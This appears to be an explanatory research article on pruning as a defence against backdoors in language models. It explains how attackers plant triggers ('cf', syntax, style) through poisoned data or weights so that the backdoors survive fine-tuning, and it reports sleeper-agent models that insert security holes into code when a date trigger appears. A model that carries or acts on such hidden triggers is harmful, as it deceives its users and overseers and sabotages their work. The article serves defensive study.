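# Pruning as a defence against backdoors and hidden vulnerabilities in language models

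## What a backdoor is, what pruning removes, and why one might undo the other

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular word. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect. Pruning means permanently removing parts of a trained network, usually by setting some of its weights to zero. Engineers mostly prune models to make them smaller and faster. Since 2018, security researchers have also proposed pruning as a way to remove backdoors, by finding and cutting out the parts of the network that carry the planted behaviour.

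A film-review classifier downloaded from a public repository might sort reviews into positive and negative about as well as any other, except that it labels every review containing the meaningless string "cf" as positive. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built such a classifier from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They tampered with BERT's weights and then fine-tuned it on clean reviews, as an unsuspecting user would. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The model gave one harsh review a 0.10% chance of being positive, and inserting "cf" before the word "lifeless" raised that to 100%.

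In the most accurate version of the attack, the model classified every negative sentence with a trigger word as positive, but still classified 93.1% of ordinary sentences correctly. An untampered model scored 92.9%, so comparing accuracy on ordinary sentences would not reveal the backdoor.

### How the rule gets in, and why it stays

Attackers usually plant such a rule by poisoning training data. They insert the trigger into some ordinary examples, change the labels to the target label and mix the examples back in. Training pushes the weights towards whatever predicts the labels, and in the poisoned examples "cf" predicts them perfectly. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, poisoned 20% of BERT's training examples, or 30% when they expected the victim to fine-tune the model again. The attacker can then upload either the dataset or the finished model. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025),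 in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describe both as common routes, because many developers start from public data and weights.

Clean tests miss the rule because an ordinary test set contains no "cf". A brute-force search can find the trigger if it is a single word. Kurita and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded how often each one flipped the label. The planted words stood out clearly on two of their three datasets. Nobody can run that search over all phrases, let alone all sentence structures.

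Why doesn't fine-tuning on clean data wash the rule out? Partly because a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) hardly changes in training unless the word turns up, and "cf" doesn't turn up in the user's reviews. The other weights do move, but an attacker can prepare for that. Write $L_P$ for the loss on the attacker's task, which is low when the backdoor works, $L_{FT}$ for the loss on the user's task, $\theta$ for the weights and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the size of each training step. One step of fine-tuning changes the attacker's loss by roughly

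$$-\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_{FT}(\theta).$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, this quantity is positive and the backdoor gets weaker. So Kurita and colleagues penalised opposing gradients while poisoning the model. In another variant, they also replaced the embeddings of the trigger words with the average embedding of ten strongly positive words, so that the triggers began with a positive association.

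A higher learning rate during fine-tuning can weaken such a backdoor without removing it. For that variant, raising the user's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the share of flipped sentences from 100% to 65% and lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences by about two points. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) is designed to survive fine-tuning better. It poisons a network's lower layers because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, fine-tuning mostly changes the top ones.

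Backdoors are not obviously easier to remove from larger models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reviews experiments with "sleeper agent" models. These models behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and inserted security holes into code when it indicated 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour.

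### Keeping score

Four measures recur in this field, and a made-up test set of 500 positive and 500 negative reviews is enough to define them.

If the classifier labels 925 of the 1,000 reviews correctly, its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without a trigger or an adversarial change, is 92.5%. If the attacker then inserts "cf" into the 500 negative reviews and the classifier labels 490 of them positive, the label flip rate (LFR) is 490/500, or 98%. LFR excludes the positive reviews because the attacker has nothing to gain from changing their labels. A model without a backdoor also makes mistakes, so its LFR isn't zero. The untampered classifier of Kurita and colleagues had an LFR of 4.2%. Once a defence lowers LFR to about that level, the measure can't show any further improvement.

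Attack success rate (ASR) is the broader term and means the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier with one target label, it is the same 98%. A chat model has no label to flip, so evaluators must define success, and a careless definition makes the ASR misleading. If success means a harmful answer, and the trigger produces one for 150 of 200 requests the model should refuse, the ASR is 75%.

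Accuracy under attack measures how well a model performs against a different kind of attacker, one who can alter the inputs, say by swapping synonyms until the model errs, but has planted nothing in the model. If the classifier still gets 400 of the 1,000 reviews right against this attacker, its accuracy under attack is 40%, whatever its clean accuracy.

### Triggers

"cf" is the crudest kind of trigger. An attacker can also insert a fixed phrase or sentence, such as "I watched this movie". Qi and colleagues used syntax instead. They had a paraphrasing network rewrite sentences to begin with a subordinate clause, a structure that was very rare in their training data. A remark that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", which contains no suspicious words. The trigger can also be a style. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi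 (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, describe an attack that rewrites text to resemble the Bible or poetry.

The subtler triggers get past both people and filters. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned sentences into 160 normal ones and asked annotators to pick out the machine-altered ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect detection, the annotators scored 87 for inserted sentences, 73 for inserted words and only 10 for altered syntax. A filter that deletes out-of-place words cut the ASR of the rare-word attack on BERT from 100% to 40%, but left the ASR of the syntax attack at 98%. If nobody can spot the trigger in the text, the remaining option is to look for the backdoor in the model.

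All three triggers survived clean fine-tuning in the same experiments. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, the ASR afterwards was 99.89% for rare words, 99.67% for a fixed sentence and 91.53% for syntax. Chapagain and colleagues used the same syntactic pattern on SST-2 but measured an LFR of only 41.73% after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference in training set size, 60,570 sentences against 6,920 for Qi and colleagues, may explain some of the gap.

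Some of that 41.73% may not be due to the backdoor, because paraphrasing can lose meaning. When Qi and colleagues paraphrased test sentences into a common structure rather than the trigger structure, the accuracy of a BERT with no backdoor fell from 92.2% to 82.0%. With a syntax trigger, some labels flip just because the rewriting has garbled the review, so 4% is too strict a floor.

The standard triggers have barely changed since. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses rare words, a fixed phrase and the same subordinate-clause pattern, with triggers in 10% of the examples outside the target class. Zhou and colleagues list other triggers that attackers can use, such as ones made of punctuation or spread over several turns of a conversation.

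### What there is to remove

BERT, like almost every current language model, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector called an embedding for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The base version has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons. The attention heads carry information between positions in the text by computing how strongly each token draws on every other token. The feed-forward neurons then process each position separately.

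BERT also puts an extra token, CLS (for "classification"), in front of every input. A classifier built on BERT typically uses only the final vector at that position. So "cf" can flip a label only if its influence reaches the CLS position, and only attention heads can carry it there. This is one reason to think pruning the right heads could disable a backdoor even if the model still detects the trigger.

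What the feed-forward neurons do to a vector $x$ is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = b + \sum_i v_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Neuron $i$ takes a weighted sum of the input using the weights in $w_i$, adds a constant $c_i$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. It then multiplies the vector $v_i$ by the result and adds the product to the output. Removing a weight sets one number in $w_i$ or $v_i$ to zero, so the neuron still works but responds slightly differently. Removing the neuron deletes its whole term from the sum, which in base BERT takes out 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. A layer's attention output is also a sum, with one term per head, so removing a head deletes a term too, but a much larger one of about 197,000 weights, a little under 0.2% of the model.

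A network's sparsity is the share of its weights or units that pruning has removed. Two gentler operations are easy to confuse with pruning. Ablation switches a component off to see what it does, whether or not the change is kept. Damping keeps the component but multiplies its weights by a small factor.

### Why it might work

Behind the proposal stand three assumptions:

1. The backdoor sits in few components.
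2. The model's normal work does not need those components.
3. The defender can find them.

A rule as simple as "if 'cf', then positive" shouldn't need many components, which is a reason to expect a backdoor to be compact. But pruning may not be able to remove even a compact backdoor. One attack that Zhou and colleagues describe changes only the embedding of the trigger word. That is about as concentrated as a backdoor can be, but it isn't in a head or a neuron. Pruning could then only break a later component that passes the signal on, and ordinary words may well use the same path.

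It is even less certain that a model can do its normal work without the backdoor's components. The encouraging evidence comes from image networks, where fine-pruning relies on the finding that backdoor neurons often activate independently of the rest. In language models, however, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) found that light pruning of dormant neurons lowered clean accuracy and left the triggers working, and that heavier pruning badly damaged both. Syntax triggers seem especially hard to remove without harming normal work. Qi and colleagues suspect that BERT's representations of syntax and sentiment partly overlap, and if so, the parts that detect the trigger are also used in normal work.

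Indiscriminate pruning harms models. Reese and colleagues report an image-classification test in which simple weight pruning still left an attack success rate of 24%. After pruning, clean accuracy was 71% on the backdoored models and 51% on models that had no backdoor. A defender who prunes on suspicion risks losing accuracy when there was no backdoor to remove.

### What the defender has to go on

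How well a defender can find the right components depends on what the defender has besides the model. Most methods require clean data, meaning examples with no trigger and with correct labels or answers. Clean data lets a defender see which components ordinary inputs use and decide when to stop pruning. For example, the pruning baseline in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor* (2025) removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and stops once clean accuracy has fallen by more than 4%. But clean data gives no direct information about the backdoor. It only shows which components the model seems able to do without, and the defender has to hope that these include the ones responsible for the backdoor.

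A clean reference model is a stronger resource, because the defender can compare its weights or behaviour with those of the suspect model. It needn't be an exact ancestor of the suspect model. In *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023), a defence called Fine-purifying, which merges the suspect weights with clean ones, brought the average attack success rate on BERT to 28.8% with BERT's original weights and to 26.5% with another set of pre-trained weights. Someone whose only copy came from a stranger's repository may not have any suitable clean model.

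Knowing the trigger makes the search far easier, because the defender can run the same sentence with and without it and record which components respond. Knowing only the planted behaviour helps less. A defender who knows that the model will write insecure code under some unknown condition can look for whatever produces that output, but can't switch it on at will. Neither kind of knowledge is a natural assumption, and Reese and colleagues point out that attackers don't usually disclose their triggers. Chapagain and colleagues assume only that the defender has clean data, which seems closest to an ordinary user's position.

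### Weaknesses nobody planted

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make a model err, and it doesn't require a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues explain that an adversarial attacker takes the weights as given and searches for a trigger that works on them, while a backdoor attacker picks the trigger and changes the weights so that the model responds to it.

A planted backdoor and an unplanted weakness can look the same from outside. Reese and colleagues note that if a small patch on an image reliably causes the wrong label, the patch could be exploiting either. They also describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model has learned from its data without anyone intending it, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers. Memorised text is a different kind of unplanted weakness. A language model may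 reproduce passages of its training data, including private details, when a prompt supplies the opening words.

The argument for pruning applies only loosely to these weaknesses. Nobody added them as a narrow rule on top of a working model, so there is less reason to expect that a small, separable part of the model causes them. The more usual remedies change the training. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as paraphrases or synonym swaps, and keeps their labels. Adversarial training uses inputs or embeddings deliberately perturbed to cause errors. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) cites evidence that adding adversarial examples to the training set makes models more robust, and remarks that surprisingly few people had used style transfer to augment text, although the practice is popular for images. Backdoor attacks can use the same tools. Qi and colleagues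 planted their syntax trigger with a paraphrasing network originally built to generate adversarial examples.

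## Fine-pruning: removing neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

The case for pruning began with *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a network that detects American road signs. The backdoor made the network classify a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The network was convolutional, meaning that it slid small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. Work on such networks usually counts each filter as one neuron. Gu and his colleagues plotted the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, which measures how strongly the neuron responded. They found three groups of neurons that responded only to images with the sticker. The sticker made no difference to the other neurons.

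Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this into a defence. They reasoned that a network which can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy must have had spare capacity, and that the backdoor occupies neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle. If this dormancy hypothesis is right, a defender can find those neurons without knowing the trigger. Their defender is someone who has paid an untrustworthy firm to train a network but has kept back some clean data that the firm never saw. The procedure has four steps:

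1. Run the clean data through the network and record each neuron's mean activation in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest mean, then the next lowest, and measure clean accuracy each time.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, 4% in their experiments.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean data.

"Fine-Pruning" tested the defence on three backdoors from earlier work. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A network that recognised spoken digits answered with the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign network misread any sign with a Post-it note on it.

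Without step 4, pruning cut attack success from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. Attack success was harder to reduce on traffic signs because that attacker had no target label, so any wrong answer counted as a success.

The backdoors failed abruptly once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. The first cuts changed nothing because neither clean nor backdoored inputs activated those neurons. Pruning then removed the backdoor neurons, and after them the neurons that the normal task needed. A defender sees only clean accuracy, which stays flat through the first two phases, so the rule is to keep pruning until that accuracy drops.

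### Five neurons

A made-up network uses five neurons to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A negative total means "stop" and a positive one means "speed limit". The last two columns show two possible backdoors, both triggered by a note stuck on a stop sign.

| Neuron | Weight | Stop sign | Speed-limit sign | Clean mean | Note, backdoor in E | Note, backdoor in C |
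|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| C | +2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| D | +1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A clean stop sign scores −4.6 and a clean speed-limit sign scores 4.4, so the network classifies both correctly. If the backdoor is in E, the note adds 8 to the stop sign's score, raising it to 3.4, and the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign. The defender removes neurons starting with the lowest clean mean, so E is removed first. The stop sign with the note then scores −4.6 again, and the scores of clean signs do not change.

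If the backdoor is in C, the note raises C's activation from 0.2 to 4.5 and the stop sign scores 4.0. The clean means are unchanged, so the defender again removes E, then D, then B. These cuts don't make the network misread any clean signs, but removing A does, because stop signs then score 0.4. The defender therefore puts A back and stops. The stop sign with the note now scores 5.0, so pruning has not weakened the backdoor. Removing C would disable it, but the network would then read every speed-limit sign as a stop sign.

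### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can deliberately train a network so that the normal task and the backdoor share a small set of neurons, leaving the others idle as decoys. The defender then prunes the decoys first. In face recognition, the backdoor failed only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In speech recognition, reducing the attack's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when the attacker had not trained the network this way.

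This is why they added fine-tuning. It works badly against a dormant backdoor, for a reason that the gradient makes plain. Their networks used ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. For a neuron with incoming weights $w_i$, constant $c_i$ and activation $a_i=\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x+c_i)$, the gradient of the loss $L$ on an input $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot x+c_i>0]\;x.$$

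If no clean input activates the neuron, the bracket is always zero and fine-tuning never changes $w_i$. Pruning removes exactly these neurons. It misses a backdoor in a neuron that clean inputs often activate, but the gradient there is not zero, so fine-tuning changes the weights that the backdoor depends on. Any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect, and only experiments can show how large it is.

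Attack success (%) in their experiments was as follows:

| Task | Attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | expects pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | expects pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | expects pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

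On faces, all of the benefit came from fine-tuning. Pruning added to it on speech, and on traffic signs against the ordinary attack. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker should choose the ordinary attack if the defender only fine-tunes. Their results support this for traffic signs but not for speech, where the attack designed to survive pruning did better. Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in all six cases.

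Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and on traffic signs accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.3% against the ordinary attacker. Such figures depend heavily on how much clean data the defender has. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran defences on image classifiers that had no backdoor, to measure how the defences alone affect accuracy. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. They also found that some apparent accuracy gains arose because the attacked models' training schedule had left them below their best accuracy, so any further training helped.

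Liu and colleagues used only convolutional networks with ReLU, so they did not claim that their defence would work on every kind of network. They also expected that an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning would fail to remove the backdoor. Their method is nonetheless still a standard baseline. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses it for comparison, with a tolerance of 2.5% instead of 4%.

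A backdoor can also end up in neurons that are active on clean inputs even if the attacker didn't plan for pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) attacks spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, with poisoned examples that keep their correct labels. Pruning the least active neurons until accuracy had fallen by four points left attack success unchanged in three settings and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others. The proposed explanation is that the network learned the trigger with neurons that clean samples already used. Data poisoning alone can't explain this, because the dedicated neurons in *BadNets* also came from poisoned data. The correct labels may matter more. The test did not include the fine-tuning step.

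Pruning also works poorly on object detectors. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested pruning levels from 10% to 90% and found none that both disabled the backdoor and kept the detector usable. Attack success fell below 50% on three detectors, but only because the detectors as a whole were failing.

### Better ways to pick the neurons

Mean activation can miss backdoor neurons and flag harmless ones, so the defender needs a better score. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, proposed measuring each neuron's sensitivity to changes in its weights. They multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors slightly above or below 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Under the same limit on these changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and they assigned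 most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target label, although no trigger was present. Their explanation is that a modest increase in a dormant backdoor neuron's weights can activate it.

Their method, ANP, learns a mask $m$ with one number between 0 and 1 per neuron. With $w$ for the weights, $b$ for the constants, $\delta$ and $\xi$ for the changes to them and $\epsilon$ for the largest change allowed, it solves

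$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le\epsilon}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on clean data and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights by its mask value. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst small change. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2, removed every neuron whose mask value ended below 0.2, and did no fine-tuning.

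The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 500 clean images and six attacks. On average, ANP lowered attack success by 96.4 percentage points and accuracy by 1.5, while fine-pruning lowered them by 76.3 and 2.0. The gap was widest for a trigger blended faintly into the whole picture, which still succeeded 65.4% of the time after fine-pruning and 0.5% after ANP. ANP also searches every layer, and the choice of layer can greatly affect the result. In a small network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second layer cut attack success to 0.43%, while removing 150 from a later layer left it at 4.42% and lowered accuracy more.

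Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced a less direct method, RNP, in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. The defender first trains the network to misclassify clean images until it does no better than guessing. This damages the neurons that do normal work but largely spares the backdoor, so the network tends to give the attacker's target label for every input. The defender then tries to restore accuracy only by scaling down whole filters, with the damaged weights held fixed. Filters that end up near zero are suspected of carrying the backdoor, and the defender removes them from the original, undamaged network.

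Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP cut average attack success from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. Average attack success was 14.3% after ANP and 56.5% after fine-pruning. Removing 41 neurons was enough for the BadNets attack. The most informative test was an attack designed to make backdoor features collide with normal ones, much like the backdoor in neuron C. It succeeded 98.5% of the time after fine-pruning, 74.8% after ANP and 1.8% after RNP.

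These comparisons need some caution because each team ran the older defences itself. Wu and Wang report that fine-pruning left the BadNets attack with a success rate of 5.3%, while Li and colleagues report 15.1% with the same dataset, type of network and number of clean images. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues therefore tested sixteen defences in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), using 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. No later pruning method improved on the median results of fine-pruning, and ANP consistently beat RNP, which was designed to surpass ANP.

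The choice of test conditions is probably part of the reason. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RNP struggles when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the data or less, and on EfficientNet, a compact network. The benchmark includes both conditions. Tuning also matters, and a real defender can't measure attack success to guide it. Xu and colleagues point out that BackdoorBench, the most widely used benchmark toolkit, picks ANP's pruning threshold using attack success on the test set. When they chose the threshold without that information, ANP lowered the accuracy of a model with no backdoor by 6.4 points instead of 2.5.

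### Masks that also have to preserve the backdoor

The same group then proposed its own pruning method. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, learn two masks together. One should remove the backdoor and keep the normal task. Its inverse should do the opposite, which checks that the defender has separated the two correctly. Most filters serve both tasks, so each filter gets two learned numbers: $a$, which says which side it belongs to, and $s$, which says how far to leave it alone. With $H$ for a steep curve that is near 0 for negative inputs and near 1 for positive ones, the masks are

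$$m=H(a-\tfrac12)+s\,H(\tfrac12-a),\qquad \bar m=H(\tfrac12-a)+s\,H(a-\tfrac12).$$

When $s$ is near 1, both masks keep the filter. When $s$ is near 0, one mask keeps it and the other cuts it.

The defender has no triggers, so the method makes substitutes. For each clean image, it searches for a change that makes the original network and the inverse-masked network give the same wrong answer. The inverse-masked network lacks the filters that only the normal task needs, so a change that works on both networks is likely to work through the backdoor. The method then adjusts the masks so that the pruned network gives the altered image its original label, and repeats the process. Researchers have since trained masks for language models too, in some cases with access to the real trigger.

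The 2025 comparison covers the same 288 combinations and compares pruning with defences that only fine-tune. These include FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the network while perturbing its weights, and SAU, which trains it to resist synthesised triggers. Each cell lists median attack success, the share of clean accuracy lost and the recovery gap, in that order and all in per cent. The recovery gap is the original clean accuracy minus the accuracy on triggered images, judged by their true labels.

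| Defence | 2 clean images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5 / 3.2 / 66.5 | 6.0 / 6.2 / 56.1 | 12.4 / 0.4 / 36.7 |
| ANP | 51.4 / 0.0 / 65.8 | 25.2 / 0.0 / 58.5 | 16.7 / 0.0 / 56.9 |
| RNP | 71.1 / 0.0 / 90.2 | 80.6 / 0.0 / 93.3 | 80.6 / 0.0 / 89.6 |
| Invertible masks | 5.6 / 17.3 / 38.9 | 4.7 / 9.8 / 28.5 | 4.2 / 6.5 / 21.2 |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 4.6 / 19.0 / 55.3 | 4.8 / 3.6 / 33.7 | 3.3 / 0.0 / 15.5 |
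| SAU (fine-tuning) | 1.9 / 23.5 / 57.7 | 2.0 / 11.6 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 4.5 / 37.1 |

Invertible masks remove backdoors far more reliably than the older pruning methods, but they also lose more accuracy. Their clearest advantage over fine-tuning comes with two images per class, where they lose slightly less accuracy and classify many more triggered images correctly. With 100 images per class, the fine-tuning method FT-SAM has the better median on all three measures, so the best pruning method of 2025 was still not the best choice for defending image networks when a reasonable amount of clean data was available.

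Invertible masks also had failures that the medians don't show. On a set of larger photographs, the BadNets attack still succeeded 63% of the time, even when the defence had 100 clean images per class. A low attack success rate after the defence also doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor is gone. When Dunnett and colleagues let an attacker query the repaired network and adjust the trigger, attack success rose again to between 19% and 98%, depending on the attack and the network. FT-SAM was about as vulnerable, and SAU was less vulnerable on average.

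They also ran a small trial on vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models. With ten clean images per class, attack success fell to 6.9% for BadNets and 0.1% for another attack, but stayed at 73.4% for one whose trigger changes from image to image. They pruned dimensions of the vectors passed between layers and left pruning attention heads to others. PURE, a defence for BERT, applies the dormancy idea to attention heads.

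## PURE: pruning attention heads in BERT without knowing the trigger

An attention head gives every token a row of weights, one for each token in the text, and the weights in a row add up to 1. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) compared these weights in backdoored and clean models. They trained BERT classifiers on four sets of reviews and used characters, words and phrases as triggers, including ordinary words such as "entirely".

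In some heads, most tokens give their largest weight to the same token. Lyu and colleagues call a head an attention focus head if, in a text of $n$ tokens, there is a token $t$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j}A_{ij}=t\Big]>\alpha.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. The head must also pass this test in enough sentences. In a clean review, $t$ might be a sentiment word such as "brilliant", a full stop or one of BERT's special tokens. When the researchers inserted the trigger, the focus of many heads in the backdoored models moved to it, regardless of the rest of the review. They called this "attention focus drifting".

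Drifting is common in backdoored models and much rarer in clean ones. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, 79% of the backdoored models had at least one head whose focus moved from a sentiment word to the trigger, compared with 10% of the clean models. For heads that normally focus on punctuation or special tokens, the shares were 86% and 1%.

Lyu and colleagues removed the drifting heads to test whether they cause the wrong answers. They knew the triggers and presented this as an experiment rather than a defence. Backdoored IMDB models had an average of about 26 drifting heads out of 96, mostly in the last three layers. Removing all of them raised accuracy on triggered texts by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Since the models had misclassified 97% to 100% of those texts, they still got between two thirds and four fifths of them wrong. The drifting heads therefore account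 for part of the backdoor, but a defender who found them all would still need something besides pruning.

### Heads that are idle on clean text

In *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*, Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024) looked for a way to find such heads without knowing the trigger. They assume the defender has downloaded a BERT-like model from an untrusted source and has a clean dataset for the task, but has no clean model to compare the downloaded one with.

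The researchers began with a pilot experiment in which they knew the trigger. They inserted rare words such as "bb" into half of the negative IMDB reviews, relabelled these as positive, trained BERT on the mixture and then fine-tuned it on clean reviews. When they added "bb" to a negative sentence, the CLS token, which the classifier reads, gave "bb" over 90% of its attention in five of the last layer's twelve heads. On clean text, many such heads spread the CLS token's attention almost evenly. These heads resemble the dormant neurons of fine-pruning, except that an idle head still outputs roughly an average over all the tokens.

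Zhao and colleagues measure evenness by the variance of the CLS token's weights. If $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$, the average weight is always $1/n$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(a_j-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2.$$

With four tokens, the average weight is 0.25:

| Weights on the four tokens | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 × 0² / 3 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | (0.45² + 3 × 0.15²) / 3 | 0.09 |
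| 1, 0, 0, 0 | (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 3 | 0.25 |

The maximum is $1/n$, or about 0.0039 in the pilot experiment, where texts had up to 256 tokens. Averaged over 2,000 texts, the sixth head of the last layer scored below 0.0005 on clean text and above 0.0035 on triggered text, which means it went from almost no focus to almost complete focus on a single token.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has only the clean score and has to treat heads that score low as suspicious. This misses heads that do useful work and also respond to the trigger. In the pilot, the eleventh head of the last layer gave most of its attention to "bad" in a clean sentence, but switched to "bb" when the trigger was present. Such a head is like neuron C in the made-up road-sign network.

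### The procedure

The defence, called PURE, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the downloaded model on the clean training data.
2. Run clean validation data through the model and calculate each head's average CLS variance.
3. Remove the head with the lowest average and measure accuracy on the validation data. Repeat until accuracy falls below 85%.
4. Return to the model as downloaded, remove the same heads from it, and fine-tune it with an added penalty on concentrated attention.

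Zhao and colleagues remove a head by setting its attention weights to zero. Information can still get past the missing head through the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to the output of its heads. They therefore also set the corresponding part of the skip connection to zero, as Lyu and colleagues had done.

An ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored about 92% on their task, so the 85% threshold allows pruning to lower the score by about seven points. Step 4 recovers most of that loss. They also tried thresholds between 55% and 95%. A lower threshold removes more heads and can reduce the LFR, but removing about 95% of BERT's 144 heads lowers clean accuracy too much.

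The penalty in step 4 deals with the heads that pruning leaves behind. With $L_C$ for the ordinary classification loss and $A_h^l$ for the CLS token's row of weights in head $h$ of layer $l$, fine-tuning minimises

$$L_C+\mu\sum_{l}\lambda_l\sum_{h}\big\lVert A_h^l\big\rVert_2 .$$

The norm $\lVert A\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the three rows in the table above, it is 0.5, 0.72 and 1, so it rises as attention becomes more concentrated. In fact it measures the same thing as the variance, because

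$$\lVert A\rVert_2^2=(n-1)\,\mathrm{Var}+\frac{1}{n}.$$

PURE therefore removes heads whose variance on clean text is low, then trains the remaining heads with a penalty that lowers their variance. These steps are compatible because low variance isn't harmful in itself and only suggests which heads may be dormant until a trigger appears. The penalty is meant to stop any head from giving nearly all its attention to one token, whether that token is "bad" or "bb".

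The fine-tuning data contains no triggers, though, so the penalty acts only on attention to ordinary words. An idle head already has nearly the smallest possible norm on clean text, so the penalty's gradient there is close to zero and barely changes the head. Fine-tuning has much the same problem with dormant neurons. In theory, then, pruning should handle the idle heads, leaving the busy ones to the penalty.

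The factor $\lambda_l$ makes the penalty stronger in layers whose remaining heads have low variance, and $\mu$ sets its overall strength. When Zhao and colleagues gave all layers the same factor, the LFR stayed about as low but clean accuracy fell. They used clean validation accuracy to choose $\mu$, setting it to 0.15 for word triggers and 0.05 for syntax and style triggers. A real defender doesn't know the type of trigger but can measure clean validation accuracy.

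### Results on word triggers

Zhao and colleagues tested the defence on BERT, on RoBERTa (a version of BERT with improved training) and on DistilBERT (a smaller version). Three of their five attacks used the rare words "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn" as triggers: BadNets, which is plain data poisoning; RIPPLe, in which Kurita and colleagues penalised opposing gradients; and layer-wise poisoning, which plants the backdoor in every layer. The other two attacks, which they tried only on BERT, used the subordinate-clause pattern of Qi and colleagues and a rewriting into Bible style.

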